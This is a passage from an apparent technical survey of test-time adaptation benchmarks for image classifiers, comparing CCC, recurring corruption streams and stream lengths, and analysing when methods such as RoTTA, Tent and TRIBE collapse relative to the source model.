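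The streams contain fewer types of corruption than the procedure suggests. The pseudocode draws from all 15 types, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* lists 14 for CCC-Hard, 13 for CCC-Medium and only four for CCC-Easy: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast. Brightness is missing from all three lists, which makes sense because brightness alone does not lower the source model's accuracy to any of the targets, even at severity 5.

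The short list for CCC-Easy is harder to explain, and it conflicts with a figure in *RDumb* that shows a CCC-Easy path from Gaussian noise to motion blur. If the list is right, each of the four types enters about 41 times in a run at the middle speed, which makes CCC-Easy close to a recurring stream in random order. Its milder results would then be less informative about how methods handle new conditions. Testers can check which types appear in their own runs by logging them as they arrive.

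### Regular and random schedules

Every stage in a standard run has the same number of images. Real conditions vary in duration, and fog may lift in ten minutes or last all day. A regular schedule may also favour methods that reset the model at fixed intervals, such as RDumb.

To test this, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* introduced a variant of CCC with random durations. According to the main text, each corruption lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. An appendix gives the same three numbers for standard CCC, but as images per stage.

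The durations are unlikely to be batches per stage. With batches of 64 images, the average stage would then take about 171,000 images, and a single 41-stage transition on CCC-Hard would take about 7 million, nearly the whole of a standard run. The durations may instead be images per stage, with "batches" written by mistake, or batches per complete transition. In the second case, a transition would last between 64,000 and 320,000 images, which is not far from the standard range of 41,000 to 205,000 on CCC-Hard, so both readings remain plausible. Anyone rebuilding the variant should state which unit they use.

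The experiment compared ETA and ROID with and without a full reset every 1,000 adaptation steps. These are the accuracies on CCC-Hard, in percent:

| Method | Regular schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.41 | 1.83 |
| ETA with periodic resets | 9.46 | 11.88 |
| ROID | 9.63 | 16.51 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 14.03 | 15.99 |

Resets raised ROID's accuracy by 4.4 points under the regular schedule and lowered it by half a point under the random one. According to the paper, this suggests that a fixed reset schedule can hurt accuracy when changes are both hard and unpredictable.

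The evidence for that reading is weak. The regular column is a single run, with 2,000 images per stage and seed 43, and single runs on CCC-Hard vary a lot. Over the nine standard runs, ROID's accuracy without resets ranged from 8.72% to 17.12%, so its 16.51% on the random schedule is within the normal range. Resets helped in all nine runs, by 0.13 to 8.62 points. The three smallest gains, all under one point, came in the three runs where ROID did best without resets. The random run fits this pattern. ROID was already doing well, so resets had little damage to undo and still lowered accuracy while the model readapted, and their timing may not have mattered.

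The random stream may also have been easier. ETA scored 1.83% on it, compared with at most 0.67% on any standard CCC-Hard run. The comparison does not include the source model's accuracy on the random stream, which would have shown whether the images themselves were less difficult.

The CCC-Easy results support the paper's argument better, although the paper gives them less attention. ETA without resets scored about the same on both schedules, 43.46% and 43.17%, so the random stream was probably no harder. With resets, it scored 49.53% on the regular schedule but 47.36% on the random one, which is lower than in any of the nine standard CCC-Easy runs. Random timing therefore seems to have reduced the benefit of periodic resets by about two points, though ETA still scored four points higher with them than without. Resets lowered ROID's score by about 0.2 points on both schedules. Repeating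 the comparison over several random schedules, and reporting the source model's accuracy alongside, would show how much of the reversal on CCC-Hard comes from timing and how much from the particular run.

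## Building a stream in which the same conditions return

A CCC run never shows the same stretch of images twice, so the tester judges an adapting model mainly against a frozen one. With a recurring stream, the tester can also compare the model's results with its earlier results on the same images. A recurring stream is much easier to build than CCC because it needs no calibration and no new images.

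### The recurring protocol

Hoang and colleagues designed the test with surveillance cameras in mind, since a fixed camera records the same changes of light day after day. The tester chooses D conditions and presents them to the adapting model in order, then repeats the sequence without restoring the source weights. Each pass is a visit, and the standard run has K = 20 visits. With two conditions and three visits, the stream would be fog, snow, fog, snow, fog, snow.

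Hoang and colleagues built four such streams. Three use the 15 corruptions at severity 5. The fourth uses DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles, and takes a model trained on photographs through clip art, paintings and sketches. The step counts below assume batches of 64.

| Image set | Images per visit | Images in 20 visits | Adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 150,000 | 3,000,000 | 46,900 |
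| CIFAR-100-C | 150,000 | 3,000,000 | 46,900 |
| ImageNet-C, 5,000 per corruption | 75,000 | 1,500,000 | 23,400 |
| DomainNet | 72,712 | 1,454,240 | 22,700 |

Every visit uses the same images, so the source model scores the same each time. If an adapting model does worse on visit 5 than on visit 1, the cause must be changes carried forward from earlier adaptation, not harder or unfamiliar images. Uneven difficulty, which makes CIN-C curves hard to read, matters less here because every visit contains the same easy and hard corruptions. The tester can also compare a single condition across visits, such as fog on visits 1 and 12.

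### Keeping images of one class together

The streams of Hoang and colleagues also have temporally correlated labels. This feature comes from practical TTA, an earlier single-pass protocol that Maharana and colleagues credit to the paper that introduced RoTTA.

The correlation comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. A common procedure divides the sequence for one condition into time slots, then draws a set of proportions for each class and uses it to distribute that class's images among the slots. A parameter δ controls how even the proportions are. A small δ puts most of a class's images into one or two slots, while a large δ spreads them almost evenly.

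Here is an invented example with three slots and 100 images of each class:

| Class | δ = 0.1: slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | δ = 10: slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 96 | 4 | 0 | 29 | 38 | 33 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 99 | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| Ship | 12 | 88 | 0 | 35 | 31 | 34 |

At δ = 0.1, a typical batch of 64 from slot 1 has 57 cats, seven ships and no dogs. At δ = 10, it has about 18 cats, 25 dogs and 21 ships. In both cases, the whole sequence contains 100 images of each class.

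The number of slots matters as much as δ. With n slots, the average probability that two images of the same class land in the same slot is

(δ + 1) / (nδ + 1).

For the three slots above, this gives 0.85 at δ = 0.1 and 0.35 at δ = 10. With one slot per class, δ = 0.1 gives 0.55 for ten classes but only 0.10 for 100 classes. This probably explains why Hoang and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10-C but 0.01 for CIFAR-100-C, which raises the probability back to about one half. They also used 0.1 for ImageNet-C, but with 5,000 images in 1,000 classes, each class has only about five images, so a batch of 64 must contain around 13 classes or more, however small δ is.

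On CIFAR-10-C, the correlation alone made several methods worse than the source model, whose error was 43.5%. On the first visit, before any condition had returned, CoTTA's error was 82.2%, EATA's 81.6% and ROID's 72.7%. ROID's error was still 72.7% on visit 20, so it had failed at the start and then got no worse. Someone who saw only the last visit could easily mistake this for slow collapse.

Results on ImageNet-C conflict. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, CoTTA's accuracy on CIN-C was 35.5% with mixed classes and 35.3% with δ = 0.1, while ETA's was 43.6% in both cases. Only a few methods lost much accuracy, among them PETAL, which fell from 37.3% to 21.8%. Yet Hoang and colleagues, also with δ = 0.1, measured an error of 98.6% for CoTTA on its first visit to ImageNet-C. The slots or CoTTA's settings may have differed. Papers would be easier to compare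 if they reported the average number of classes per batch as well as δ.

The network may matter too. *IMSE* (Baek, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a vision transformer to one corruption at a time. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 1.0 to 0.05 reduced the method's accuracy only from 68.9% to 68.4%. The transformer has no batch normalization layers, so it has no batch statistics for an unbalanced batch to distort.

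### RoTTA and PeTTA, visit by visit

RoTTA's class-balanced memory protects it from correlated labels at first, and PeTTA uses the same kind of memory. The table gives their error rates in percent.

| Stream | Source | Method | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 15 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | RoTTA | 24.6 | 25.5 | 38.2 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
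| | | PeTTA | 24.3 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | RoTTA | 35.5 | 35.2 | 45.3 | 61.5 | 75.4 | 84.5 |
| | | PeTTA | 35.8 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | RoTTA | 68.3 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| | | PeTTA | 65.3 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.2 |
| DomainNet | 45.3 | RoTTA | 44.3 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 59.7 | 72.7 | 85.3 |
| | | PeTTA | 43.8 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 42.9 |

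After one visit, RoTTA and PeTTA are within three points of each other on every stream, so a single-pass test would give little reason to prefer either. By visit 20, RoTTA is far worse than the source model on all four streams, while PeTTA ends each run slightly better than it began.

Even two or three visits could be too few to reveal collapse. RoTTA improved on the second visit on three of the four streams, and on ImageNet-C its error fell by 6.5 points over the first three visits. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that RoTTA benefits from repetition. RoTTA later got worse, fairly steadily on the CIFAR streams but abruptly on ImageNet-C, where its error jumped from 82.7% to 95.1% between visits 7 and 8.

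The PeTTA figures are averages over five random seeds. The standard deviation of the 20-visit average was about 0.1 points on the CIFAR streams and at most 0.5 on the other two. PeTTA's small changes after the first few visits therefore mean little, but RoTTA's decline is far too large to be chance. However, Hoang and colleagues developed PeTTA alongside the test, and PeTTA uses feature statistics from images like the source data.

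Testing on one dataset isn't enough to show that a method avoids collapse. TRIBE had lower error than PeTTA on every visit to CIFAR-10-C, where TRIBE's error rose only from 15.3% to 18.0%. On ImageNet-C, however, TRIBE's error rose from 63.6% to 99.9%.

An average over all visits can hide the decline. On the ImageNet-C stream, EATA and MECTA both averaged an error of 89.0%, but EATA rose from 60.4% to 99.0%, while MECTA, a memory-saving method, started at 77.2% and levelled off near 91%. *Class-aware Domain Knowledge Fusion and Fission for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) repeats the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions for ten rounds to test whether methods keep what they have learned, but compares them by mean performance. Results for each round would show this more directly.

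### Fixed and shuffled orders

In the standard run, motion blur always comes first and impulse noise last, so every new visit begins with the same jump from noise to blur. If one transition damaged the model, repeating it 20 times could produce a decline that other orders would not.

Hoang and colleagues tested this by reshuffling the corruptions at the start of every visit, with three random seeds on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. RoTTA's error still climbed past the source model's, while PeTTA's stayed level. They therefore kept the fixed order, which is easier to reproduce. The check covered only those two methods, and each corruption still appeared exactly once per visit, for the same length of time.

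### The same photographs every time

Over 20 visits, the model sees every corrupted picture 20 times. Each photograph appears under 15 corruptions, so the model sees some version of it 300 times. PeTTA's early gain on ImageNet-C, where error falls from 65.3% to 59.1% by visit 4, might therefore come from repeated exposure to the same 5,000 photographs, whereas a real camera would not capture the same scenes again.

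Although the model never receives labels to memorize, it might classify a photograph correctly under a mild corruption such as brightness, train on that prediction, and then do better on the same photograph under heavy noise. Repetition could also reinforce mistakes, as in CCC. The standard protocol can't separate these effects from the effect of a recurring corruption.

Baek and colleagues repeat each corruption with new images. They split the 50,000 images of each corruption into ten sets of 5,000 and use a different set in each round. Their network is a vision transformer. Besides Tent and CoTTA, they test ViDA, which adds small trainable modules to the network, and their own IMSE-Retrieval, which stores what it has learned about a condition and reloads it when a similar one appears. The table gives accuracy in percent.

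| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Lead over source, round 1 | Lead over source, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.2 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | – | – |
| Tent | 53.3 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| CoTTA | 49.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| ViDA | 53.7 | 57.2 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| IMSE-Retrieval | 63.7 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 14.5 | 15.3 |

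Using fresh images in each round makes some rounds harder than others. The source model's accuracy ranged from 49.2% to 50.7% and was lowest in round 1, so a method's lead over the source model is a better guide than its raw accuracy. IMSE-Retrieval's raw accuracy rose 1.6 points between the first round and the last, but its lead grew by only 0.8. It is the only one of the four methods designed to exploit returning conditions, yet it gained the least from their return, perhaps because it was already so far ahead in round 1.

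Tent, CoTTA and ViDA improved on the source model by 3.5 to 5.3 points, so a model can improve over repeated visits without seeing the same corrupted images again. It remains unknown how much of PeTTA's gain came from familiarity with repeated images, because Baek and colleagues used a different network and different methods. A direct test would run one method for ten rounds on a single set of 5,000 images, then for ten rounds on fresh sets, and compare the results. In Baek and colleagues' design, the same photograph may also return under a different corruption, so a stricter version would first divide the photographs into ten groups and use each group in only one round.

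The ten rounds contain exactly the same images as CIN-C, but each corruption appears ten times, for 5,000 images each time, instead of once for 50,000. Running a method on both streams would therefore isolate the effect of recurrence, and it would take little compute. The supply of images limits the design, since a longer run needs smaller sets or new photographs.

### Repeating only the hardest corruptions

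A stream that visits all 15 corruptions includes easy stretches, as CIN-C does. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* removes them by keeping only the corruptions on which the source model scores below 10%. At severity 5, these are Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast. The stream shows 5,000 images of each and repeats the sequence 20 times.

These are the accuracies by visit, in percent. ASR (adaptive and selective reset), the paper's own method, restores the layers nearest the output when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes.

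| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| ETA | 30.6 | 36.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| CoTTA | 18.8 | 33.5 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| RoTTA | 12.5 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 13.0 |
| PeTTA | 11.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.4 |

This stream exposed surprisingly little collapse, even though it was built from the hardest corruptions. ETA scored about 36% at the end, compared with 0.3% on CCC-Hard in the same paper. The paper describes the recurring stream as easy to adapt to.

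One likely reason is that the whole run has only 400,000 images, or 6,250 adaptation steps, about half as many as CIN-C. The conditions are also less varied than they look, because three of the four are noise. *DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) found that what a model had learned from Gaussian noise worked almost as well on shot noise as training on shot noise itself, with errors of 40.4% and 39.9%. On contrast, what the model had learned from Gaussian noise raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%. The stream is therefore closer to two alternating conditions, noise and contrast, than to four separate ones.

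As on CCC-Hard, the source model's accuracy is too low to be a useful threshold. RoTTA's accuracy fell from 21.9% on visit 7 to 13.0% by visit 20, which a comparison with the source model would not reveal. PeTTA also passes that comparison, and its accuracy stays flat, but it is 25 points below ROID's, and stability is of little use if the model has barely adapted.

CoTTA's curve helps explain why it failed in the tests of Hoang and colleagues. They argue that CoTTA looked stable over ten visits to street scenes because the class order there was not correlated. Its accuracy nearly doubled over 20 visits here, in a run that also appears to have used mixed classes, so repetition alone evidently does not make CoTTA collapse.

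The same paper applies its selection rule to pictures in different styles. It keeps four styles on which the source model scores below 50%: clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. This stream has 109 classes instead of 1,000, and it revealed more deterioration. ETA's score fell from 41.2% to 34.2%, close to the source model's 32.5%, and RoTTA's fell from 39.9% to 34.3%. The paper suggests that having fewer classes may bring collapse on sooner.

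### Returns at unpredictable times

Real conditions rarely recur at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues describe a car on a mountain highway passing through sunshine, dark tunnels, valley fog and sudden rain, some of them only for a moment. Their Continual Dynamic Change protocol imitates this with a Dirichlet distribution over conditions instead of classes. When δ is small, each condition arrives in one long block. As δ grows, the blocks become shorter and the changes harder to predict. Their main experiments use δ = 1.

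On ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, the new schedule raised ViDA's error from 43.4% to 52.1%. DPCore, the method they propose, keeps separate learned inputs for different kinds of condition. Its error rose only from 39.9% to 42.1%. They argue that methods with many trainable parameters need long exposure to each condition, and that learning from one condition can interfere with the next.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* ran the protocol on its four-corruption stream. The effect was much smaller. These are mean accuracies over all 20 visits, in percent:

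| Method | Fixed order | δ = 1 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 35.9 | 35.3 | 34.9 |
| ROID | 38.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 41.6 | 40.1 | 40.0 |

The 40.0% for ROID with ASR at δ = 10 is a rough estimate from the accuracies on individual visits, not a reported mean. The method ended that run at 41.7%.

Unpredictable timing worsened the results of ETA and ROID by at most 1.3 points, and ROID did no worse at δ = 10 than at δ = 1. The contrast with ViDA may arise because ViDA adjusts about 14 million parameters, while ETA and ROID adjust about 53,000. The stream may matter as much, because a switch from one kind of noise to another is only a small change.

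The paper also points to sudden drops when ROID resets to the source weights, which it does every 1,000 steps. At δ = 1, for example, there is a drop from 36.9% to 34.0% on the fourth visit. But a similar drop, from 38.3% to 35.1%, occurs on the same visit in fixed order, so the resets are the more likely cause.

*SloMo-Fast* (2025) proposes an intermediate design called Cyclic-TTA, which repeats groups of related corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather. The intervals between returns are meant to vary. With K groups and a repetition rate r, the group at step t is

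c(t) = ((t − 1) mod (K·r)) mod K + 1.

For any whole number r, however, this reduces to (t − 1) mod K + 1, a plain cycle. With five groups, for example, step 17 gives group 2 whether r is 3 or any other whole number. A builder who wants conditions to return irregularly has to sample the durations separately.

### Measuring what the model has gained

A recurring stream can reveal improvement as well as damage. If a model does better on its second visit to fog than on its first, it may have retained something useful from the first visit, or it may adapt slowly and have needed more steps on any corruption. Slow adaptation could explain most of CoTTA's rise from 18.8% to 37.2% on the four-corruption stream, since the first visit lasted only about 310 steps.

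A useful control restores the source weights at the start of every visit, so that nothing carries over. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA this way on ImageNet-C, and its error stayed between 67.0% and 68.1%. Without the resets, it was 62.1% on visit 2 and 61.8% on visit 3. Carrying updates forward therefore lowered RoTTA's error by about five points before it became severely harmful. On CIFAR-10-C, carrying updates forward gave no benefit on visit 2, where the error was 25.3% with resets and 25.5% without.

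*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* measures retention by comparing the accuracy on each condition with the best earlier accuracy on it, then averaging the differences. A positive value means that the model is still improving, and a negative one means that it has got worse. On visit 10, ETA with ASR scored +0.58, but it scored −1.94 without the component that restores earlier learning. The measure is slightly biased against stable methods because the best of nine earlier results is partly luck, so a model whose accuracy fluctuates around a constant level will tend to score below zero.

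### How the test differs from CCC

The two kinds of stream lead to the same conclusion about RoTTA and PeTTA. Hoang and colleagues ran both methods on CCC for 80,000 steps, or about 5.1 million images. The source model's error was about 83%. RoTTA's error reached 100% about halfway through, while PeTTA's began at 67% and ended at 65%. They take this agreement as support for using the recurring stream as a simpler diagnostic tool.

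The agreement does not extend to every method. CoTTA finished the four-corruption stream 34 points above the source model, but in the same paper it scores only 17.5% on CCC-Easy, where the source model scores 33.9%. EATA, by contrast, comfortably beats the source model on CCC-Medium with a ResNet-50 but collapsed on the ImageNet-C stream of Hoang and colleagues, where the class order was correlated.

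A recurring stream lacks CCC's steady difficulty and unfamiliar mixtures of corruptions, but it lets the tester compare a model's performance on the same conditions over time, and so tell lasting benefit from lasting damage. It can also include a wider range of data, such as paintings and sketches, because it needs only a set of labelled test images for each condition, whereas CCC requires corruptions whose strength the builder can adjust in small steps.

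## Choosing how long the stream must be

A stream has to be long enough for the slowest failure the tester wants to catch to appear, and nobody knows in advance how long that takes. Published runs give some idea, including the visit-by-visit results of Hoang and colleagues, which show when each method's error first rose above the source model's, and a few experiments that test the same method on the same stream at several lengths.

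### When each method fell behind the source model

On ImageNet-C, a visit has 75,000 images and the source model's error is 82.0%. EATA stayed below that error for five visits and reached 84.2% on the sixth. The table lists every method that beat the source model on visit 1 of a recurring stream but did worse than it on a later visit. The last two columns show how much the model had processed before the failing visit began, assuming batches of 64.

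| Stream | Method | Error on visit 1 (%) | Source error (%) | First visit above source | Images before that visit | Adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | MECTA | 77.2 | 82.0 | 2 | 75,000 | 1,200 |
| ImageNet-C | EATA | 60.4 | 82.0 | 6 | 375,000 | 5,900 |
| ImageNet-C | RoTTA | 68.3 | 82.0 | 7 | 450,000 | 7,000 |
| ImageNet-C | TRIBE | 63.6 | 82.0 | 11 | 750,000 | 11,700 |
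| CIFAR-10-C | RoTTA | 24.6 | 43.5 | 7 | 900,000 | 14,100 |
| CIFAR-100-C | RoTTA | 35.5 | 46.5 | 6 | 750,000 | 11,700 |
| DomainNet | RoTTA | 44.3 | 45.3 | 4 | 218,000 | 3,400 |

A tester who stopped after one visit to ImageNet-C would have rejected only CoTTA, whose error was 98.6%, and passed the other eight adapting methods, with EATA ranked first. By visit 20, four of those eight had a higher error than the source model, including EATA, at 99.0%. PeTTA had moved from fourth place after one visit to first.

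Ten visits would not have been enough either. They contain 750,000 images, the same number as CIN-C, and TRIBE's error on the tenth visit was 79.8%, still lower than the source model's. Its error rose to 85.0% on visit 11 and was 99.4% on visit 13. A tester who looked only at the running average would have needed even more visits, because TRIBE's did not pass 82.0% until visit 18.

RoTTA failed on all four streams, after 218,000 to 900,000 images. Much of that spread comes from how much better than the source model it was at the start. RoTTA began one point better on DomainNet and almost 19 points better on CIFAR-10-C. But its error rose faster on CIFAR-10-C, by about 2.8 points per 100,000 images between visits 2 and 7, compared with 2.0 on DomainNet between visits 2 and 4. The number of images a method takes to fail on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the number on another.

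Some runs ended before the method's rising error reached the source model's. On CIFAR-100-C, TRIBE's error rose from 33.8% to 44.9% over 20 visits, ending 1.6 points below the source model's. *One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this as evidence that a strong single pass does not guarantee stability. Its figures match the earlier ones to the decimal, so it probably reprints them rather than reporting an independent run.

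A short test can also make a method look worse than it is. RMT, the teacher-student method of Döbler and colleagues, had an error of 50.5% on its first visit to CIFAR-100-C, four points worse than the source model. It then improved slowly and matched the source model by visit 12.

### Runs that differ only in length

Sójka and colleagues ran each method once through the standard corruption sequence and then 20 times, keeping the settings the same. These are mean accuracies over the whole run, in percent, with batches of 64 and mixed classes:

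| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 1 pass | 20 passes | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Batch-statistics baseline | 79.2 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Tent | 77.8 | 20.1 | 37.3 | 11.1 |
| EATA | 79.8 | 61.6 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| AdaContrast | 82.6 | 81.8 | 34.8 | 18.8 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 56.0 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| RoTTA | 80.9 | 82.3 | 32.4 | 13.2 |
| PETAL | 76.6 | 56.3 | 32.9 | 36.8 |

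Every method in the table beat the source model after one pass. After 20 passes, three had fallen below it on CIFAR-10-C and two on ImageNet-C, and only Tent had done so on both. CoTTA instead improved on ImageNet-C and ended with the best score of any method tested there, which could not have been predicted from a single pass.

In a simpler experiment to isolate the teacher's effect, Sójka and colleagues kept only AdaContrast's contrastive loss, which compares two altered views of an image. They paired it with either the usual moving-average teacher or a frozen teacher that keeps the source weights. After one pass of ImageNet-C, the student's accuracy was 35.5% with the moving-average teacher and 35.4% with the frozen one. Over 20 passes, its mean accuracy was 22.1% with the moving-average teacher and 36.9% with the frozen one, a gap of 14.8 points.

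When the comparison was repeated with CoTTA's loss, the moving-average teacher fell from 27.3% to 7.9%, while the frozen one rose from 28.8% to 31.3%. The declines began after the second pass with one loss and after the third with the other, so even a two-pass stream might not have shown them.

Twenty repetitions can be too few when the teacher moves more slowly. Sójka and colleagues also ran CoTTA with the teacher's smoothing factor β raised from 0.999 to 0.9999. After 20 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C, this version averaged 78.3% accuracy, ten points more than CoTTA with a frozen teacher. In a longer run of 100 repetitions, it fell below the frozen version. The dataset for the longer run is ImageNet-C in the main text but CIFAR-10-C in the appendix and its graph. On both datasets, the slow teacher was ahead of the frozen one after 20 repetitions.

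The failure may have come so late because the slow teacher loses the source model's weights more gradually. After n steps, the source model's share of the teacher is βⁿ. Twenty passes of CIFAR-10-C take about 46,900 steps, which leaves a share of 0.9% when β is 0.9999. With the usual β of 0.999, the share drops to 0.9% after only two passes. By this measure, a 20-pass test of the slow teacher is about as demanding as a two-pass test of the normal one, and matching a 20-pass test of the normal teacher would take 200 passes.

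A test that ends too early would also miss TRIBE's deterioration. On the recurring CIFAR-10-C stream, its error was 18.0% on visit 10 and again on visit 20, 1.5 million images later. A tester could reasonably have called the method stable at that point. When Hoang and colleagues ran it for 40 visits, it clearly deteriorated, while PeTTA stayed level.

### The conflict over Tent on CIFAR-10-C

Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5 and saw no collapse, but Sójka and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 20.1% over just 3 million. Consistent with the second result, Maharana and colleagues report that Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds, compared with 43.5% for the source model. This disagreement matters because Press and colleagues rely on the 100-million-image run when they call CIFAR-10 an outlier for entropy minimization in *The Entropy Enigma*.

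Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, also found no collapse, on a much shorter stream. The three experiments compare as follows:

| | Press and colleagues | Sójka and colleagues | Guha Majumdar and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Not stated for this run | WideResNet-28 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Optimizer | Not stated for this run; SGD in the main experiments | Adam | Adam |
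| Learning rate | Not stated for this run; 0.00025 in the main experiments | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | Not stated for this run; 64 in the main experiments | 64 | 200 in the main experiments |
| Stream | Severity-5 corruptions joined end to end | 15 severity-5 corruptions, repeated 20 times | Six severity-5 corruptions in blocks of 32 batches |
| Length | 100 million images | 3 million images | 256 batches, about 51,000 images at 200 a batch |
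| Tent's result | No collapse | 20.1% mean accuracy | No collapse |

Stream length is enough to explain why Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse. Their stream took 256 adaptation steps, while 20 repetitions take 46,900. Their main experiments restore the source weights for each condition and run for 50 steps, and there Tent averaged 81.4% accuracy at severity 5. In Sójka and colleagues' results, Tent averaged 77.8% over one continuous pass of about 2,300 steps, already below the batch-statistics baseline, and 20.1% over 20 passes. Both groups used Adam at the same learning rate on the same type of network, so their results are consistent with a single decline in accuracy as the stream gets longer, although the batch sizes differ.

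Length can't explain why the 100-million-image run didn't fail, since it was 33 times as long as the one that did. The optimizer is a plausible cause, if Press and colleagues kept the settings of their main experiments. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small gradients can still produce steps of normal size.

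This matters for entropy minimization because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. In the two-class example from the background section, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.18 when the top class has a probability of 0.70 to 0.007 when it has a probability of 0.999. The steps would shrink about 26-fold under SGD, and the model might nearly stop changing, whereas under Adam it could keep drifting. The fourfold difference in learning rate would add to this contrast.

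None of these experiments isolates the effect of the optimizer, and the network may matter too. On a vision transformer, Tent gained accuracy over the ten ImageNet-C rounds of Baek and colleagues. Different standards of failure may also cause confusion. For a second CIFAR-10-C run, with gradual changes, Press and colleagues say only that Tent does not fall to chance level, which is 10%. A mean accuracy of 20.1% would also meet that standard. Running Tent with both optimizers on one WideResNet-28, for 20 repetitions each, would show whether the optimizer is responsible and would take 6 million small images in total.

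### What long runs cost

Each CCC run takes about 117,000 adaptation steps, so the full set of 27 runs takes 3.2 million steps per method. Sójka and colleagues used one of the 27, a CCC-Medium run at the fastest speed. Their experiments, on CCC and other streams, each took between 30 minutes and 36 hours on a single graphics card. At 36 hours a run, the full set would take one card about 40 days per method.

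Slow methods can make even one run impractical. Sójka and colleagues estimated that one CCC run with MEMO would take 972 hours, so they stopped after 623,000 images. Stopping early loses little information, because MEMO adapts to each image separately and then discards the update, so it can't deteriorate over time.

Recurring streams of small images take much less time to run. On the same hardware, CoTTA took 40.7 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, and RoTTA took 27.7. At those speeds, 20 visits would take CoTTA about 3.4 hours and RoTTA 2.3, and 100 visits would take CoTTA 17 hours. A tester can therefore run CIFAR-10-C well past the usual 20 visits, though RoTTA's crossing times show that the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

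### Shortened CCC runs

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, reduced the computation by using nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images each, for a total of 9 million images instead of the 67.5 million in the nine full runs. The method under test extends RDumb by resetting when the model's predictions change abruptly rather than at a fixed interval.

A million images is a reasonable length for testing the original RDumb. It resets the model to its source weights every 64,000 images, or about 15 times in such a stream, so damage can't carry over past a reset. The argument is weaker for two of Mishra's four variants, which only blend the adapted weights with the source weights at each reset and so keep some of the earlier changes.

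The results don't show whether a million images would expose collapse in a method without resets, because Mishra reports only the source model and resetting methods. Other experiments suggest that a stream of that length would catch the faster failures. On CCC-Medium, ETA's cumulative accuracy fell below the source model's within 477,000 images. In the CCC run of Hoang and colleagues, RoTTA's error averaged 85% between about 430,000 and 860,000 images, compared with 83% for the source model, and 92% over the next 430,000. But CoTTA's cumulative accuracy is only known to have fallen below the source model's within 3.3 million images, so a million-image run could end well before CoTTA fails. On the recurring CIFAR-10-C stream, a million-image run would end partway through the visit on which RoTTA first did worse than the source model.

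A shorter run also contains less variety. At the slowest speed, a CCC-Medium transition lasts about 170,000 images on average, so a million images include only about six changes of corruption, compared with about 29 at the fastest speed. Scores from shorter and full runs are also not interchangeable. RDumb averaged 41.6% on Mishra's streams and 38.9% on the full runs of Press and colleagues. This 2.7-point gap is about as large as the 2.6 points by which Mishra's best variant beat RDumb.

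### Why a run without collapse is inconclusive

A run that ends in collapse shows that the method collapses with those settings on that stream, but a run without collapse doesn't rule out collapse later. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they record those survival times as "at least" the number of years observed. Testers can likewise report "no collapse within 3 million images".

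Early improvement is weak evidence of how accurate a model will be later in the stream. Press and colleagues built a toy classifier with one batch normalization layer and one linear layer, and used Tent to adapt it to two versions of the same two-class data that differed only in how much noise lay roughly at right angles to the direction separating the classes. Accuracy rose at first on both versions. The model then settled at high accuracy on the version with less noise, but on the other it moved past the accurate weights to ones that gave confident but wrong answers.

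A level stretch is not conclusive either, and the theoretical analysis by Hoang and colleagues helps explain why. They study a classifier that sorts numbers into two groups and keeps a moving average of each group's centre. Suppose the true centres are 0 and 2, and 10% of the numbers that the classifier puts in the first group really belong to the second. The first centre then drifts towards

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

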